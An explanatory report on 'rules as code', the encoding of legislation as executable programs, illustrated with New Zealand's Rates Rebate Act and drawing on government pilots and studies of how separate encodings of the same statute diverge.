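# Encoding legislation as executable code and the risks of automated governance

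## What does it mean to turn a statute into executable code?

Rules as code is the practice of publishing an official version of legislation or regulation that a computer can run, ideally written alongside the legal text. Tax and welfare departments have run their calculations on computers for decades. The newer proposal is that the state should write and publish the program as part of making the law, instead of leaving every agency, bank and software firm to write its own afterwards. The phrase originated in New Zealand in 2018–19, according to the Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) of Jersey's legislative drafting office. *Cracking the code*, a 2020 OECD working paper, brought the idea to an international audience, and public bodies in Australia, Canada, France and the UK have adopted it in some form.

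An *encoding* is a program that represents what a legal provision requires, or the act of writing such a program. Advocates disagree about the code's legal status. A minority, according to CRLP, want the code to be the official source of law, from which software could generate the English. Most would keep the natural-language version as the *authoritative text*, the one that courts treat as the law, and use the code as explanatory material. A *divergence* is any case in which the code gives a result that the authoritative text, correctly read, does not. In a dispute, a court decides which reading is correct.

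People often confuse an encoding of a statute with a tagged copy of its text or with a statistical model trained on past decisions. New Zealand publishes its statutes in XML, a format that tags each part, section and definition. The tags let software find section 3 of an Act, but not apply it to anybody. The New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) separates text that is merely machine-readable from rules that are "machine consumable", such as a calculation or a set of eligibility criteria that software can run. A statistical model trained on a few thousand old applications for a benefit may predict quite well what the next applicant will get. But no line in the model corresponds to section 3, and if officials had been getting section 3 wrong, the model would reproduce their mistake.

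### One Act, worked through

New Zealand's *Rates Rebate Act 1973* lets homeowners on low incomes claim back some of their rates, the annual charges that councils levy on property. The Act is a good first example because its core is one short calculation, and the New Zealand pilot that launched rules as code also used it.

Start with the year's rates, subtract $160 and take two-thirds of what remains. Then take off $1 for each $8 by which the household's income exceeded a threshold. The threshold is $46,400 for a ratepayer with a SuperGold Card, the state's card for older people, and $33,210 for everyone else. It rises by $500 for each dependant. The ratepayer gets the result or $830, whichever is smaller. These figures apply from 1 July 2026; the National Party's *Rate Rebate Scheme to assist ratepayers* (2026) lists the previous ones as $45,000, $32,210 and $805. In pseudocode, the half-English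 that programmers use for planning, the rule looks like this:

```
IF the applicant was ratepayer of the home they lived in on 1 July
AND applies during the rating year:

  threshold = 33,210
      EXCEPT if the applicant holds a SuperGold Card
      when applying: 46,400
  threshold = threshold + 500 for each dependant on 1 July

  share     = two-thirds of (rates - 160)
  excess    = income in the year to 31 March - threshold,
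              but not less than 0
  reduction = excess / 8

  rebate    = share - reduction,
              but not less than 0 and not more than 830
```

Here it is for two invented households.

| | Family with one child | Retired couple |
|---|---|---|
| Rates for the year | $2,800 | $3,400 |
| Household income | $45,000 | $48,000 |
| SuperGold Card | No | Yes |
| Two-thirds of rates above $160 | $1,760 | $2,160 |
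| Threshold | $33,710 | $46,400 |
| Income above threshold | $11,290 | $1,600 |
| Reduction | $1,411.25 | $200 |
| Result before the cap | $348.75 | $1,960 |
| **Rebate** | **$348.75** | **$830** |

Nothing in the pseudocode looks controversial, but the coder had to make several choices to write it, and some of them move money.

Under the Rates Rebate Act, income includes all money that the ratepayer, and a spouse or partner living at the property, received from any source, minus eight kinds of exclusion. One exclusion covers the family tax credit. Other tax credits for parents are not on the list, so they count as income, and Whanganui District Council's *Apply for a rates rebate* lists in-work credits among the details that applicants must supply. If a coder excluded all tax credits, the program could overpay a family with $2,000 of in-work credit by $250. Another exclusion covers "capital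 money", which the Act's definitions don't explain, so the coder must decide whether it includes a withdrawal from a retirement savings account. Where a home has several owners, section 4 also adds the income of "the other persons" who live there. The coder must interpret that phrase, which presumably means the other owners and not a lodger.

Dependants are harder to encode. A child counts if, among other things, the child's care is "primarily the responsibility" of the ratepayer or partner, and it is unclear whether that covers a child who spends alternate weeks with each parent. Govt.nz's official online tool, *Rates rebate calculator*, counts a half-time child as one dependant, and its guide, *Who is eligible to get rates rebates*, also accepts children in shared care. Perhaps a court would agree that two separated parents can both have primary responsibility. If not, and if the child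 in the example alternates between parents, the family has no dependants, its threshold falls by $500 and its rebate falls by $62.50. The eligibility guide also requires the household to "care and provide for" a dependent relative. The Act's definition does not include that condition, but requires kinship, residence and a social security benefit.

The Act also uses three different dates. It assesses residence and dependants as at 1 July, the first day of the rating year, income over the twelve months that ended on the previous 31 March, and possession of a SuperGold Card on the day of application. So a woman who receives her card in October and applies in November gets the higher threshold, although she had no card on 1 July. A program that stored a single "assessment date" for each claim, a natural design, would deny her that threshold.

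Section 3 contains no rounding rule. "$1 for each $8" could mean an eighth of the excess, as in the table, or one dollar for each complete $8, which would give the family $349 instead of $348.75. Officials seem to work in whole dollars. B2B News' *Over 100,000 households turn to rates rebates amid cost pressures* (2026) puts the income limit for a household with $2,000 of rates at $42,026, which fits whole-dollar steps from the old threshold; exact division gives $42,023. Masterton District Council's *Rates Rebates* describes a rebate that slides down to $1. The difference for the family is only 25 cents, but two careful programmers could make this sort of choice differently without either noticing.

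Finally, the code must state limits that a human reader would assume. A household below its threshold has no excess income, so the pseudocode sets the excess to zero. Otherwise, a low income would produce a negative reduction and increase the payment. The last line also needs a minimum of zero, because it gives the ratepayer the smaller of two amounts, and minus $400 is smaller than $830.

### General rules and their exceptions

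Statutes usually set a general rule and then make exceptions to it. Until July 2025, the rates rebate had one threshold. Parliament then added a higher one for cardholders because, according to the *Rates Rebate Amendment Bill*, couples living only on the state pension could not get the full rebate. A programmer would treat the new threshold as an exception to a default, so the order of the lines of code now matters.

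A program can contain every number in section 3, correctly typed, and still produce the wrong amounts if it applies the rules in the wrong order. If it adds $500 to the threshold for each dependant and then replaces the threshold with $46,400 for a cardholder, the $500 is lost, and a cardholder raising a grandchild can lose $62.50. If it sets the cardholder's threshold first and the general one second, the general figure overwrites the exception, and the retired couple gets $311.25 instead of $830. The cap is even more sensitive to order. If the program applies it before the reduction instead of after, the couple gets $630 and the family gets nothing.

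Some exceptions in a statute are not labelled as exceptions. In the definition of income, one paragraph covers all money received and another covers the net income of a self-employed person's business. A program that added the two together would count a plumber's takings under the first and the profit again under the second. No sensible council officer would do that. The coder has to recognise that the business paragraph overrides the general one.

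Programmers have built several kinds of tool to cope with this structure. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes one written in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C". Under one rule, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the UK after the Act took effect and a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. To answer a question, the program works backwards from the conclusion to its conditions. It looks for other rules that establish each condition and asks the user when no rule applies. It can then display the chain of rules behind its answer. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two summer months without a lawyer's help.

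The program written by Sergot and colleagues handles exceptions through *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. If the program cannot prove that someone falls under an exception, it applies the general rule. This is usually what the drafters meant, but it gives the wrong result for foundlings. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". When nobody knows who the parents are, a naive program searches for a qualifying parent, finds none and treats the contrary as shown. It then refuses citizenship to the child the section protects. Sergot and colleagues fixed this by making the program require positive information about both parents before it could rule the child out.

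In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed a language around defaults and exceptions. A Catala program computes each legal quantity, such as the rebate threshold, by checking the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value. If none applies, the program uses the general rule's value if that rule's condition holds; otherwise the quantity has no value. If two exceptions apply and the coder has given neither priority, the program stops with an error. This error is useful because it exposes either a programmer's mistake or a flaw in the law, whereas an ordinary chain of if-statements would silently apply whichever exception came first. Exceptions can also have exceptions of their own. The running example in *Catala* is a section of the US tax code that exempts up to $250,000 of profit on the sale of a home, doubles the limit for some married couples,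 withdraws the exemption from people who used it on another sale within two years, and extends the doubled limit to some widows and widowers.

A Catala file also places each block of code directly beneath the paragraph of law it encodes, so a lawyer and a programmer can go through the two together. Catala's *Tutorial : computing your taxes* points out that when the paragraph changes, the programmer knows where to change the code.

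OpenFisca, an open-source platform that the French government developed, instead stores formulas separately from amounts and records the date from which each amount applies. That suits the rebate, because the *Rates Rebate (Specified Amounts) Order 2025* raised the amounts but preserved the old ones for earlier years. A system that overwrote the old amounts could no longer check claims for those years. The Service Innovation Lab's *Turning the rules of government into code using OpenFisca* describes how a New Zealand government developer put the rebate into OpenFisca and offered it through an API, an interface that other programs can query.

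Decision tables are the easiest form of encoded law to read. In Decision Model and Notation (DMN), an industry standard, each row of a table is a rule, with columns for the conditions and a column for the result. The rebate threshold takes two rows, one setting it at $46,400 for people with a card and the other at $33,210 for people without one. A setting called the hit policy determines what happens when several rows match. Under one policy the top matching row applies, and under another any overlap is an error, so a policy officer who cannot program can see whether the order of the rows matters. Sergot and colleagues observed that decision tables in general suit a class of questions chosen in advance but do not support deriving other consequences of the rules.

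### Open texture and discretion

None of these tools can settle what a word means. Legal words such as "reasonable" and "vehicle" have *open texture*, which means that their application to some cases is unsettled. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a lorry, but whether it covers a mobility scooter is unclear until somebody with authority decides. The British Nationality Act uses the open-textured terms "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Even the rebate depends on where a person "ordinarily resides" and whether a child is "financially dependent", though it looks like pure arithmetic.

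*Discretion* is an official's legal power to choose between outcomes in a particular case. Under the nationality statute, the Secretary of State may extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances if he "thinks fit". Better definitions would not help a coder encode this rule, because Parliament chose to leave the outcome open.

One common response is to leave such provisions out. Merigoux and colleagues confine their language to what they call computational law, such as taxes, family benefits and pensions, where they expect little need for judgment. Catala's website warns users to think carefully before automating anything else. The New Zealand Government report likewise favours calculations, factual tests of eligibility and procedures that officials repeat often. This is prudent, but a single provision can require both calculation and judgment. The rebate is the kind of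 law these sources recommend encoding, yet someone must still decide how to treat a child who lives in the home every other week. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, makes the broader criticism that Catala's aim of "semantic equivalence" with the law assumes that all the relevant meaning can come from a single document. Jersey's CRLP acknowledges this limitation in its own modest encodings, which capture what is on the face of the legislation and omit case law and general defences such as duress.

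The alternative is to ask a person. Sergot and colleagues let their program assume that a vague condition holds and state the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." For the Secretary of State's discretion they wrote two rules, one for the standard case and one with the extra condition that the minister has so decided. CRLP builds its whole approach on asking a person. It treats a discretionary power as one more input, and its code is meant to lead a human decision-maker to the right question and then, depending on the answer, to the next. *Programming Languages and Law (2022)* describes a less common approach, a language called s(LAW) that generates a separate answer for each way of resolving an ambiguity or exercising a discretion.

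Asking a person seems the better of the two usual answers, because it leaves the judgment where the law put it. But it moves the difficulty into the wording of the question. When an applicant types "1" into the official rebate calculator's box for the number of dependants, they are applying a statutory test based on whatever summary of it the web page gives.

### The case for encoding

Supporters of rules as code complain that everyone who needs a law in software already encodes it privately, and that the versions disagree. The OECD argues that one official version that businesses and agencies could use directly would reduce this repeated translation and the errors that come with it. For example, NZ Tax Tools' *NZ Rates Rebate Calculator*, a private website, gives a maximum rebate of $790 and a threshold of $32,761 for 2025/26. It cites the 2025 Order as its source, but that Order set a maximum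 of $805 and a threshold of $32,210. A household relying on the site would expect $15 too little if it was entitled to the maximum, and could expect about $69 too much if it was on the sliding part of the scale. The site would have had the right figures if it had taken them from an official encoding.

Supporters also want to test bills before they become law. Drafters could run a bill on thousands of imaginary households, look for absurd results and fix the wording. Sergot and colleagues made this argument in 1986 and credited it to Layman Allen, who had proposed in 1957 that legal rules be written in symbolic logic. When they translated the nationality statute, they found that it made no provision for a foundling who becomes a citizen by presumption and whose foreign parents later turn up. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the state's existing software while encoding French family benefits.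 Both discoveries came after enactment, but at least the first is the kind of problem a drafter could have found beforehand.

Encoding legislation could make service faster by allowing the work to be done in parallel. At present, policy staff hand their work to drafters, drafters to business analysts, and analysts to programmers, and each group has to interpret what the last one meant. The New Zealand Government report argues that a mixed team could produce the text, the operating rules and the software together. The rebate suited this approach because in 2018 it paid at most $620, involved paperwork out of proportion to that sum, and attracted too few applicants. The time savings were still only expected. The OECD described most of the benefits as things that "could" follow, and noted that most projects were experiments that nobody had yet scaled up.

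Legislative text and code can disagree even when they are written side by side. The New Zealand team reported that its joint drafting removed the translation step, and translation errors with it. But in the sample it published, a deliberately simplified subsidy formula, the English version multiplies by 10% of the rates paid, while the Python code beside it divides by that amount.

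## What have government pilots tried, and what came of them?

That mismatched formula came from a three-week exercise in early 2018. Since then, an Australian state has coded a gaming regulation, an Australian federal department has tried coding vaccination rules, and Denmark and Jersey have changed how their officials draft laws. Germany is now buying software for a larger project.

Some of these projects turned finished laws into code, while others tried to change how drafters write laws in the first place. Only projects that involve the drafters can fix a fault in a law before Parliament enacts it, but most of the code the public has used came from programmers working on finished laws.

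### New Zealand's three-week sprint

The New Zealand government's Service Innovation Lab brought together a core team of nine in late January 2018. Five came from Inland Revenue, two from the business ministry and one from the office that drafts most legislation, and a private company lent a software developer. One group worked on the Rates Rebate Act and the other on the annual-leave rules in the Holidays Act, which payroll companies had struggled to put into software.

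According to the New Zealand Government report, both groups followed the same method. They first drew a concept model, a diagram of the things an Act deals with and how they relate, such as a ratepayer who owns a property, pays rates and makes an application. They then made a decision model, which splits the final question of how much a person is owed into smaller ones, down to whether a particular child is under 18 and lives at the property. The rebate group then wrote legal text, pseudocode and software side by side from the same diagrams.

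The Holidays Act group had trouble encoding the word "week". Employees get four weeks of paid leave a year, but the Act assumes that everybody works a standard week. For someone on irregular shifts, it is unclear how much leave they have left or how much of it a day off uses up. Better programming could not have solved this. Within three weeks, the group had moved from encoding the entitlement to redesigning it, using an idea from a family tax credit scheme. The lab decided not to publish the draft or the code because the new design was speculative and outside the group's brief.

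The rebate group did publish its code, which has other errors besides the formula. The eligibility test for people in retirement villages sets the variable "has_residential_unit" to false and requires it to be true on the next line, so as printed, no village resident can qualify. The group's decision model also accepts dependent relatives by civil union, de facto relationship or adoption, while its pseudocode accepts only blood and marriage. The lab described the software as a very simple proof of concept, and nobody was going to use it to pay rebates. Still, a team that included two legislative drafters missed these errors, though three people checking one page of code against one page of English would probably have caught them all.

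The sprint's findings about which laws suit encoding have lasted better. The team identified calculations, factual eligibility tests and compliance procedures as suitable. One such procedure was a regulation with 14 steps for certifying raw milk as fit to drink. The team saw no value in coding a provision that takes effect only once, such as one that sets up a public body. Suitability can also vary within an Act, so a drafter might group the codable provisions together. The team found it difficult to produce good code from laws that were drafted without code in mind, as nearly all existing laws were.

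Some of its advice to drafters would help human readers too. Vague conditions should come late so that they do not cast doubt on the clear ones, and definitions should not contain obligations. The team noticed that the Rates Rebate Act mixes eligibility with calculation, so every ratepayer is eligible, but for most the rebate is zero.

The team ran out of time to test whether people could try out draft rules before enactment, which is one of the main benefits supporters expect. It also had no mandate to amend either Act, so nothing from the sprint became law.

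A related New Zealand project did reach the public. In March 2018 the government's SmartStart website for new parents launched an eligibility checker covering about 18 benefits and tax credits from two agencies. Its developers found that, for many of the benefits, 80–90% of the rules seemed to come directly from legislation. The rest appeared on agency websites but not explicitly in any statute, and the developers inferred that they were internal policy. Encoding the statutes alone would therefore probably have missed some rules that officials were applying. The developers also found that "income" included child support payments for some benefits but not others, an inconsistency that a pilot confined to one Act would not encounter.

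### Coding finished law in Australia

New South Wales chose a short regulation that had just come into force, the 33-page *Community Gaming Regulation 2020*, which sets conditions for games that charities, non-profits and businesses run. The state's Department of Customer Service coded it in OpenFisca, the French platform, and first used the code for a questionnaire on the NSW Fair Trading website, according to the iTnews article *NSW govt makes its first regulation machine-readable*. The developers translated the rules by hand and published test data so that others could check their interpretation, according to OpenFisca NSW's slides, *Rules as Code*.

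Digital NSW, in *An Australian first NSW translating rules as code to make compliance easy*, describes the machine-readable rules as appearing "in tandem" with the regulation. But the regulation dates from 26 June 2020, and Bushell-Embling (2020), in *NSW introduces digital rules engine*, reported the launch of the platform on 7 October. The code may have been written while the regulation was being drafted, but a charity that wanted to use it had only the text for about three months.

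A few days before that launch report, Mowbray (2020) encoded the same regulation for the Australasian Legal Information Institute, a free legal database. Mowbray created this version, *Community Gaming Regulation 2020 (NSW)*, on 2 October and last updated it on 5 October. Its inputs include a game's gross proceeds, the total value of its prizes and the amount that goes to the benefiting organisation. By the second week of October, this short regulation had two independent encodings in different systems. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of them, although running a thousand imaginary raffles through both and examining every disagreement would have been easy and informative.

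The platform was also supposed to let businesses pick up future rule changes automatically. That feature was hardly needed, because the regulation did not change from June 2020 until at least September 2024. GovCMS, the Australian government's shared web platform, has listed the gaming check as an example of rules as code already in use. Nobody seems to have evaluated the check independently, and it is unclear whether the questionnaire still runs on the original code in 2026.

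GovCMS had its own trial in 2022. The Department of Finance chose four vendors for proof-of-concept projects. One vendor, the web company Salsa Digital, proposed rules as code in April and delivered its findings in September. It coded the rules for answering three questions: whether a person was up to date with COVID vaccinations, whether they were eligible for another, and whether their job required one. Two demonstration websites, one of them for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, used the same rules.

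Salsa Digital's *GovCMS Rules-as-Code Proof-of-Concept Whitepaper* (2022) is unusually frank about the project's difficulties. Official sources gave inconsistent rules, and although they were all dated, the team could not always tell whether a newer page replaced an older one or added to it. Salsa did not work closely with a policy expert from the health authorities, and it called its encoding "simplified (and potentially inaccurate)". The coders had a worse starting point than New South Wales did, because they had to find out what the rules were before they could code them. The project did find that "up to date" and "eligible" led to the same set of questions for everybody except people aged 30 to 49, who could be up to date and still be eligible for another dose.

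The software also caused problems. OpenFisca is suited to calculating taxes and benefits, so the developers had to adapt their methods to yes-or-no medical rules. Most rule changes required no new web development, because the websites updated with the revised numbers. But every change, however small, needed a Python programmer to edit and redeploy the code. OpenFisca also cannot hide a future rule from the public until it takes effect, which is awkward for budget measures that ministers have not yet announced.

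Salsa had not yet tested the system under heavy load or had its security tested, and it had not compared OpenFisca with alternatives. It was also the vendor and had a managed service to sell, so its conclusion that the approach was viable deserves less weight than the problems it listed. The websites were demonstrations, and no health department appears to have adopted them.

France has taken coded rules further into everyday government. People can use its Mes Aides service, which Salsa cited as a more complex use of OpenFisca, to check their eligibility for 32 social benefits. The French finance administration also uses Catala for tax law. A tax office can run the new code and the old software on the same past returns and send every discrepancy to a lawyer, which neither Australian team could do. That would not catch a misreading that both programs share, but it is a much harder test than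 a handful of invented cases.

### Changing how drafters work

Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, which writes the island's laws, runs a project that aims to make the logical structure of a draft law visible to a computer so that drafters can find mistakes in it. The project avoids automated decisions. The office's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026) describes a free "logic visualiser" that works on one provision at a time. The drafter restates the provision as an English if-then sentence, and a Microsoft Word macro converts it into L4, a programming language for legal rules. A website then draws a map of the conditions. A policy officer can click each condition to mark it as met or not met, and see whether the legal effect follows.

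Drafters cannot use the visualiser on real bills because the website is public and the bills are confidential. The office would need its own private copy. On live drafts, it uses a simpler tool that marks every defined term with a pop-up showing the definition, including definitions from a 1954 interpretation law that readers may not know applies. The office says policy officers have liked it.

The project also changed the drafters' English. The office now trains them to check what should happen when somebody fails to meet a condition, and to be careful with "must" and "may". Its work with Digital Jersey on a Google AI tool for identifying offences in legislation revealed poor habits in how offences were drafted, which the office says it has corrected. None of these improvements required an official encoding of legislation. I think a sceptic could fairly describe them as drafting improvements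 that happened to come from programmers, but drafters had had a long time to make them without programmers and had not.

The government funded the work in 2023 and 2024, and the Jersey Legal Information Board funded it for the first half of 2025. Since then it has continued without a dedicated budget, as part of the office's ordinary work and with help from volunteers. Matthew Waddington, the drafter who led it, has retired, according to a 2026 report to the States Assembly, the island's parliament. The office itself wrote the only published assessment of the work.

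Denmark's policy covers far more legislation and does not require anyone to write code. All the parties in its parliament agreed in January 2018 that new bills should be "digital-ready" from 1 July that year. According to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Brief version of guidance regarding digital-ready legislation* (2018), officials must be able to administer a law wholly or partly by digital means. Ministries follow seven principles as far as possible, including simple rules, automated processing and reuse of data the state already holds. A secretariat receives draft bills six weeks before public consultation and recommends changes. Danish authorities told the OECD that ministries adopt at least some of the secretariat's recommendations in about 75% of cases.

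Low-emission zones show how this can alter the substance of a law. Danish cities restrict older diesel lorries, buses and vans, and compliant vehicles used to carry a windscreen sticker. When stricter limits covered many more vehicles, a new law let cameras read number plates and check them against the vehicle register, which can identify the owner but not the driver. In the same law, Parliament changed who pays the fine, partly so that a computer could issue it. The owner is liable by default, unless the driver accepts responsibility.

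That may be a fair trade-off for an emissions fine. It would be much more worrying for disability benefits, where the facts in a register may be a poor substitute for assessing the person. The Danish principle allows for this, since it calls for objective criteria only where a case needs no professional judgement. But somebody has to decide which cases need judgement, and a ministry under pressure to automate has a reason to decide that few do.

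The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) is the most substantial assessment of any of these projects, although the agency that published it also hosts the secretariat. Most of the senior officials interviewed thought the policy had helped "to some extent". The percentages reported for their answers are 14, 29, 43 and 57, all multiples of one-seventh, so the agency may have interviewed only seven of them. Officials complained that politicians had often settled the important questions before drafting began. Ministries had also made little progress with older laws. The agency asked whether people thought the policy had made a difference, but their opinions cannot establish whether citizens received more accurate decisions.

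### Germany's larger plan

Germany wants to combine the two approaches by having drafters write text and code together. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, proposes that the state publish each legal norm both as text and as official executable code. *Law as Code* calls for a standard code format, free editing software, AI tools for translating existing laws, a central repository and a training programme. It suggests that Germany could build the world's most modern legal system within the current legislative period. On another version of its page, SPRIND declares that "AI can run the state", but gives its practical aim as "initiating reference implementations".

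The federal digital ministry has a more concrete method called "rulemapping", which Schmid (2026) describes in *Law as Code*, a slide presentation from the ministry. A drafter draws a provision as a tree of conditions and exceptions joined by "and" and "or", and officials or software can then work through the same tree when they apply the law. Schmid argues that legal rules are essentially models of processes or decisions, and so basically algorithms. That description does not fit provisions with open texture, or the one-off provisions that New Zealand's team thought not worth coding.

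Schmid's list of next steps includes pilots in drafting and enforcement, software for ministries and training for drafters. In June 2026 the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung advertised for suppliers. Its *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software* (2026) offers up to three companies a four-year framework agreement worth at most €4 million. That should pay for software and training, but seems very little for encoding a country's statute book. Austria's project, also called Law as Code, is still doing preparatory work, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *Law as Code* (2025).

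### Keeping the code up to date

The law rarely changes during a pilot that lasts weeks or months. New Zealand's sprint ended too soon to test an amendment, New South Wales's regulation stayed the same for years, and Salsa simulated its rule change. The best evidence about maintenance is discouraging, and it comes from people who keep benefits software running in the United States.

The Digital Benefits Network's *Cross-Sector Insights From the Rules as Code Community of Practice* (2024) reports on discussions in 2023 with government staff and with the non-profits and companies that build eligibility tools. Rules differ between states, and sometimes between regions of a state. Few governments announce changes in a form that toolmakers can use, so each organisation watches for them separately and risks missing some. If each programme changed once a year in each state, the developers of a tool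 covering five programmes in fifty states would have to handle 250 changes a year, or about one every working day.

Government staff have trouble too. One described updating old systems as "a scramble". Some agencies do not control their own software because a separate technology department runs it. In one state, where counties administer benefits, agencies announce policy in different formats, and county workers have to piece together which rules apply to a case. These anecdotes come from people who chose to join a rules-as-code group, and the network did not count how often such problems lead to a wrong decision. However, they describe systems in daily use, unlike the evidence from most of the pilots.

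Many participants wanted a common standard and a shared library of code, which would at least save everyone from tracking the same changes separately. Some also worried about losing the flexibility that caseworkers use to help people. One asked whether rules as code might just make a bad policy, designed to keep people off benefits, work more efficiently.

### How much the pilots can show about accuracy

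| Project | What its team encoded | Effect on drafting | Who assessed it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand sprint, 2018 | Simplified parts of two Acts | Trial redrafting only | Its own team | Ended in 2018 |
| New South Wales, 2020 | One gaming regulation | None reported | Nobody, apparently | Unclear |
| GovCMS, 2022 | COVID vaccination rules | None | The vendor | No known service |
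| Jersey, from 2023 | Example provisions | New tools and habits | The drafting office | Continuing without dedicated funds |
| Denmark, from 2018 | No code required | Screening of most bills | The responsible agency | Policy with no announced end |
| Germany | Pilots planned | Planned | Too early | Procuring software |

None of these projects has published an error rate. To calculate one, somebody would have to collect real cases, have experts who had not seen the code determine the right answers, and count how often the program's answers differed. The Australian teams did write test cases with expected results, which catch many programming mistakes but are much worse at catching misreadings of the law. If a coder wrongly believes that a child in shared care is not a dependant, the program and the test will both contain that error, and the program will pass.

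A small independent test would not settle the matter either. A program that gets 3% of cases wrong would still answer all of 100 randomly chosen cases correctly about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). With 100,000 applicants, it would make 3,000 mistakes. Ruling out such an error rate with reasonable confidence takes at least 100 independently checked cases without a failure, and a random sample may include hardly any of the unusual households most likely to expose a mistake.

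The choice of rules makes it even harder to generalise from the pilots. Most teams picked short, prescriptive rules to show that encoding could work. This was sensible for a first attempt, and they showed that small teams can encode such rules quickly and find real ambiguities in them. But success with a raffle regulation is weak evidence that encoding would work for a benefits system, where dozens of laws share terms and define them differently.

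*Assessment of Rules as Code methods concerning the goal of assisting citizens* (Kaptijn and Klaver, 2024) considered a larger system, a proposed Dutch assistant that would help people find and understand benefits. It assessed Dutch and French methods and concluded that none was adequate alone, though some might work in combination. The research was mostly desk-based and did not try the methods on a common problem. It proposed a useful test of affordability, which is whether a method would allow a government to model its fifty most-used regulations within two years. By comparison, the Australian and New Zealand pilots covered one regulation, one set of health rules and parts of two Acts.

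## Why do careful encodings of the same statute disagree?

Most of the pilots encoded a law only once, so they could not show whether a second team would have written the same program. Researchers have tested this more directly, some by giving several people the same statute to encode and others by re-coding a law that the state already runs in its own software. The programs differed, sometimes for trivial reasons and sometimes because the coders had read the law differently.

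If the authoritative text has a single correct reading and two programs give different answers in the same case, at least one of them diverges from the text.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's *Copyright Act 1968* over two weeks. They used Turnip, a language for if-then rules that has marks for obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exemptions. Before writing a rule, a coder must define its atoms, which are the true-or-false statements the rule will use.

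In the first week, each participant worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as the one for research or study. In the second week, the three met for two hours to agree on names for the key atoms, then worked alone again on three different sections of the Act. They had up to seven and a half hours each week, and the researchers told them to leave out case law.

The researchers measured the similarity between two coders' files by dividing the number of atoms they shared by the average number of atoms per file. They did the same for whole rules and averaged the results over the three pairs of coders. They then tidied the files by hand and measured again.

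| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise from 4.27% to 57.64% is in the similarity of atoms before the tidying, although the article's introduction describes it as an increase in the similarity of the "encoded rules" achieved by coding checks. The obvious explanation is the meeting, since people who have just agreed on a vocabulary will use more of the same words. The change of sections may also have mattered, and a study with three participants can't separate the two effects.

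The tidying standardised capital letters and verb tenses, removed words such as "the", and repaired some rules that would not run. This alone raised the similarity of atoms by 35 percentage points in the first week, so a good deal of the disagreement was in how the atoms were spelled.

No score on this measure, even a perfect one or zero, would establish whether the programs gave the same answers. For example, if one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another splits it into two, their programs share no rules but always reach the same result. Running the same invented cases through every version, as with the two encodings of the New South Wales gaming regulation, would have been more informative, but the researchers did only preliminary testing against selected court cases.

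Some of the remaining differences were legal. Section 40(2) lists five matters "to which regard shall be had" when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote an obligation to consider these matters, while the third wrote them as plain statements, so that program doesn't require anyone to consider them. In the rules the article prints, only one coder included all five. The other two left out how much of the work the person copied, unless they dealt with it in a separate rule.

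Coders also differed in how they encoded an exclusion, which may affect the result when information is missing. The Act gives copyright owners a rental right over certain works "other than a computer program". One coder made it a condition that the work is not a computer program, while another granted the right by default and made computer programs an exception. Witt and colleagues regard both versions as sound. But Turnip applies a rule only once all its conditions have been established, so if nobody has entered what kind of work it is, the second version would seem to grant the right and the first would not.

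Turnip accepted all of these versions, so the coders could not choose between them by checking the code's form. Choosing required knowing how Australian courts read the word "shall", or what Parliament wanted to happen when a fact is missing. The coders could not have asked a court in advance, because Australia's constitution allows its courts to rule only on real disputes.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

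*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) examined the advice users got from the finished programs. Fifteen teams had up to five hours to turn an excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

The excerpt covers three kinds of debt. Bankruptcy does not cancel debts for fraud or for family support, such as child maintenance. It cancels student loans only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts all agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so this part of the law should have been easy to encode. Only two of the 15 tools got it right, one from each type of team.

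Several teams believed that a fraudster could escape repayment by taking out a student loan. Other tools ended the questions once the user reported owing child support, so a parent who also had a student loan would get no advice about the loan. The law students generally understood the statute, but they passed it on to their computer scientist partners in outlines and flowcharts that often did not specify what to do about somebody with two kinds of debt, so the computer scientists guessed. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned enough about the code to write pseudocode, and the pair kept returning to the statute together.

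The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes on legal research, while the law students spent 31. The computer scientists mostly assumed that the statute's text was enough, whereas the law students looked for how courts had applied it. Burdon (2024) similarly distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpreting a rule, which lead coders to different choices.

The participants were students working for an afternoon, so their 13 failures out of 15 can't be used to estimate how often government software is wrong. Six mixed teams are also too few to show that lawyers make no difference. The computer scientists' confidence is more worrying, since 15 of the 19 were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, while none of the six law students were.

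### Unnoticed choices in French housing benefits

Housing benefits in France go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year. The rules have six methods of calculation and many exceptions. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) wanted to compare the official software with the law, but could not use the software's code. The family benefits agency had published one part, written in the old business language COBOL, in a form they found unreadable. It had not published the newer part.

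They therefore wrote their own version in Catala. A lawyer and a programmer turned 106 pages of legislation into 7,000 lines of code. This took 50 hours of coding side by side and another 120 hours of legal research and other work. The team also interviewed ten officials from the ministries that write the rules and oversee the agency.

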